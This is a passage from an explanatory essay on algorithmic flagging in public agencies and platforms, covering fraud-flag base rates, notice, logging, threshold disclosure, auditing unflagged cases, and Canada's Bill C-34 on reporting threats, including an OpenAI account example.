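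Fear of blame can distort ordinary casework too. If 7% of fraud flags are correct, an official who dismisses 100 flags without checking will miss about seven frauds, while one who investigates all 100 will put about 93 honest people through an investigation, most of whom will never complain. If managers discipline staff only for missed fraud, staff will learn to investigate every flag.

### Remedies that fit the position

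Telling people about a flag helps only if they can still do something about it. In the housing example, a text message telling the claimant that the agency had questions about her address would probably have prevented the refusal. Knowing which document is missing helps an applicant in a slow queue more than knowing the label. When software advises on a decision, the person affected needs to see the output before the decision is made, because they may be the only one who knows that the output is wrong.

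Logs are most useful where a caseworker acts on flags or advice. They should record the system's output and version, what the caseworker opened and how they responded. Uber lost its case in Amsterdam partly because it could not show what its reviewers had done. But a log that records only the caseworkers' clicks could create the crumple zone that Elish describes, since investigators would find only the caseworkers' mistakes. Agencies should also record who set the threshold, why, and how many errors they expected.

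Outsiders learn little from a published threshold alone. The housing agency chose a score of 70 to match its number of investigators, but people who see only the number could mistake it for a judgement about risk. They would learn more from the agency's reason than from the number. If people could use the exact threshold to evade checks, the agency could give it to an independent auditor and publish how many people it flags and how many of the flags prove correct.

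None of these measures uncovers the errors caseworkers never see. To find them, someone has to review a sample of the cases the system treated as unproblematic, such as files from the easy queue, automatic approvals or, where the law allows, people it did not flag. The people who set the threshold should not choose the sample or judge the results.

Canada may soon require technology companies to publish some information about how they respond to threats. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would require operators to describe any procedures for reporting serious risks to the police and disclose how often they make such reports, according to a summary by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that the bill was still before a parliamentary committee in early December.

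That figure would leave out the accounts that staff reviewed and decided not to report, which would have included the Tumbler Ridge account. The technology law clinic CIPPIC notes that the Canadian government and OpenAI reportedly discussed letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations. If those experts also reviewed a random sample of the accounts that OpenAI closed without reporting, they could judge whether the threshold was too high before another attack drew attention to it.
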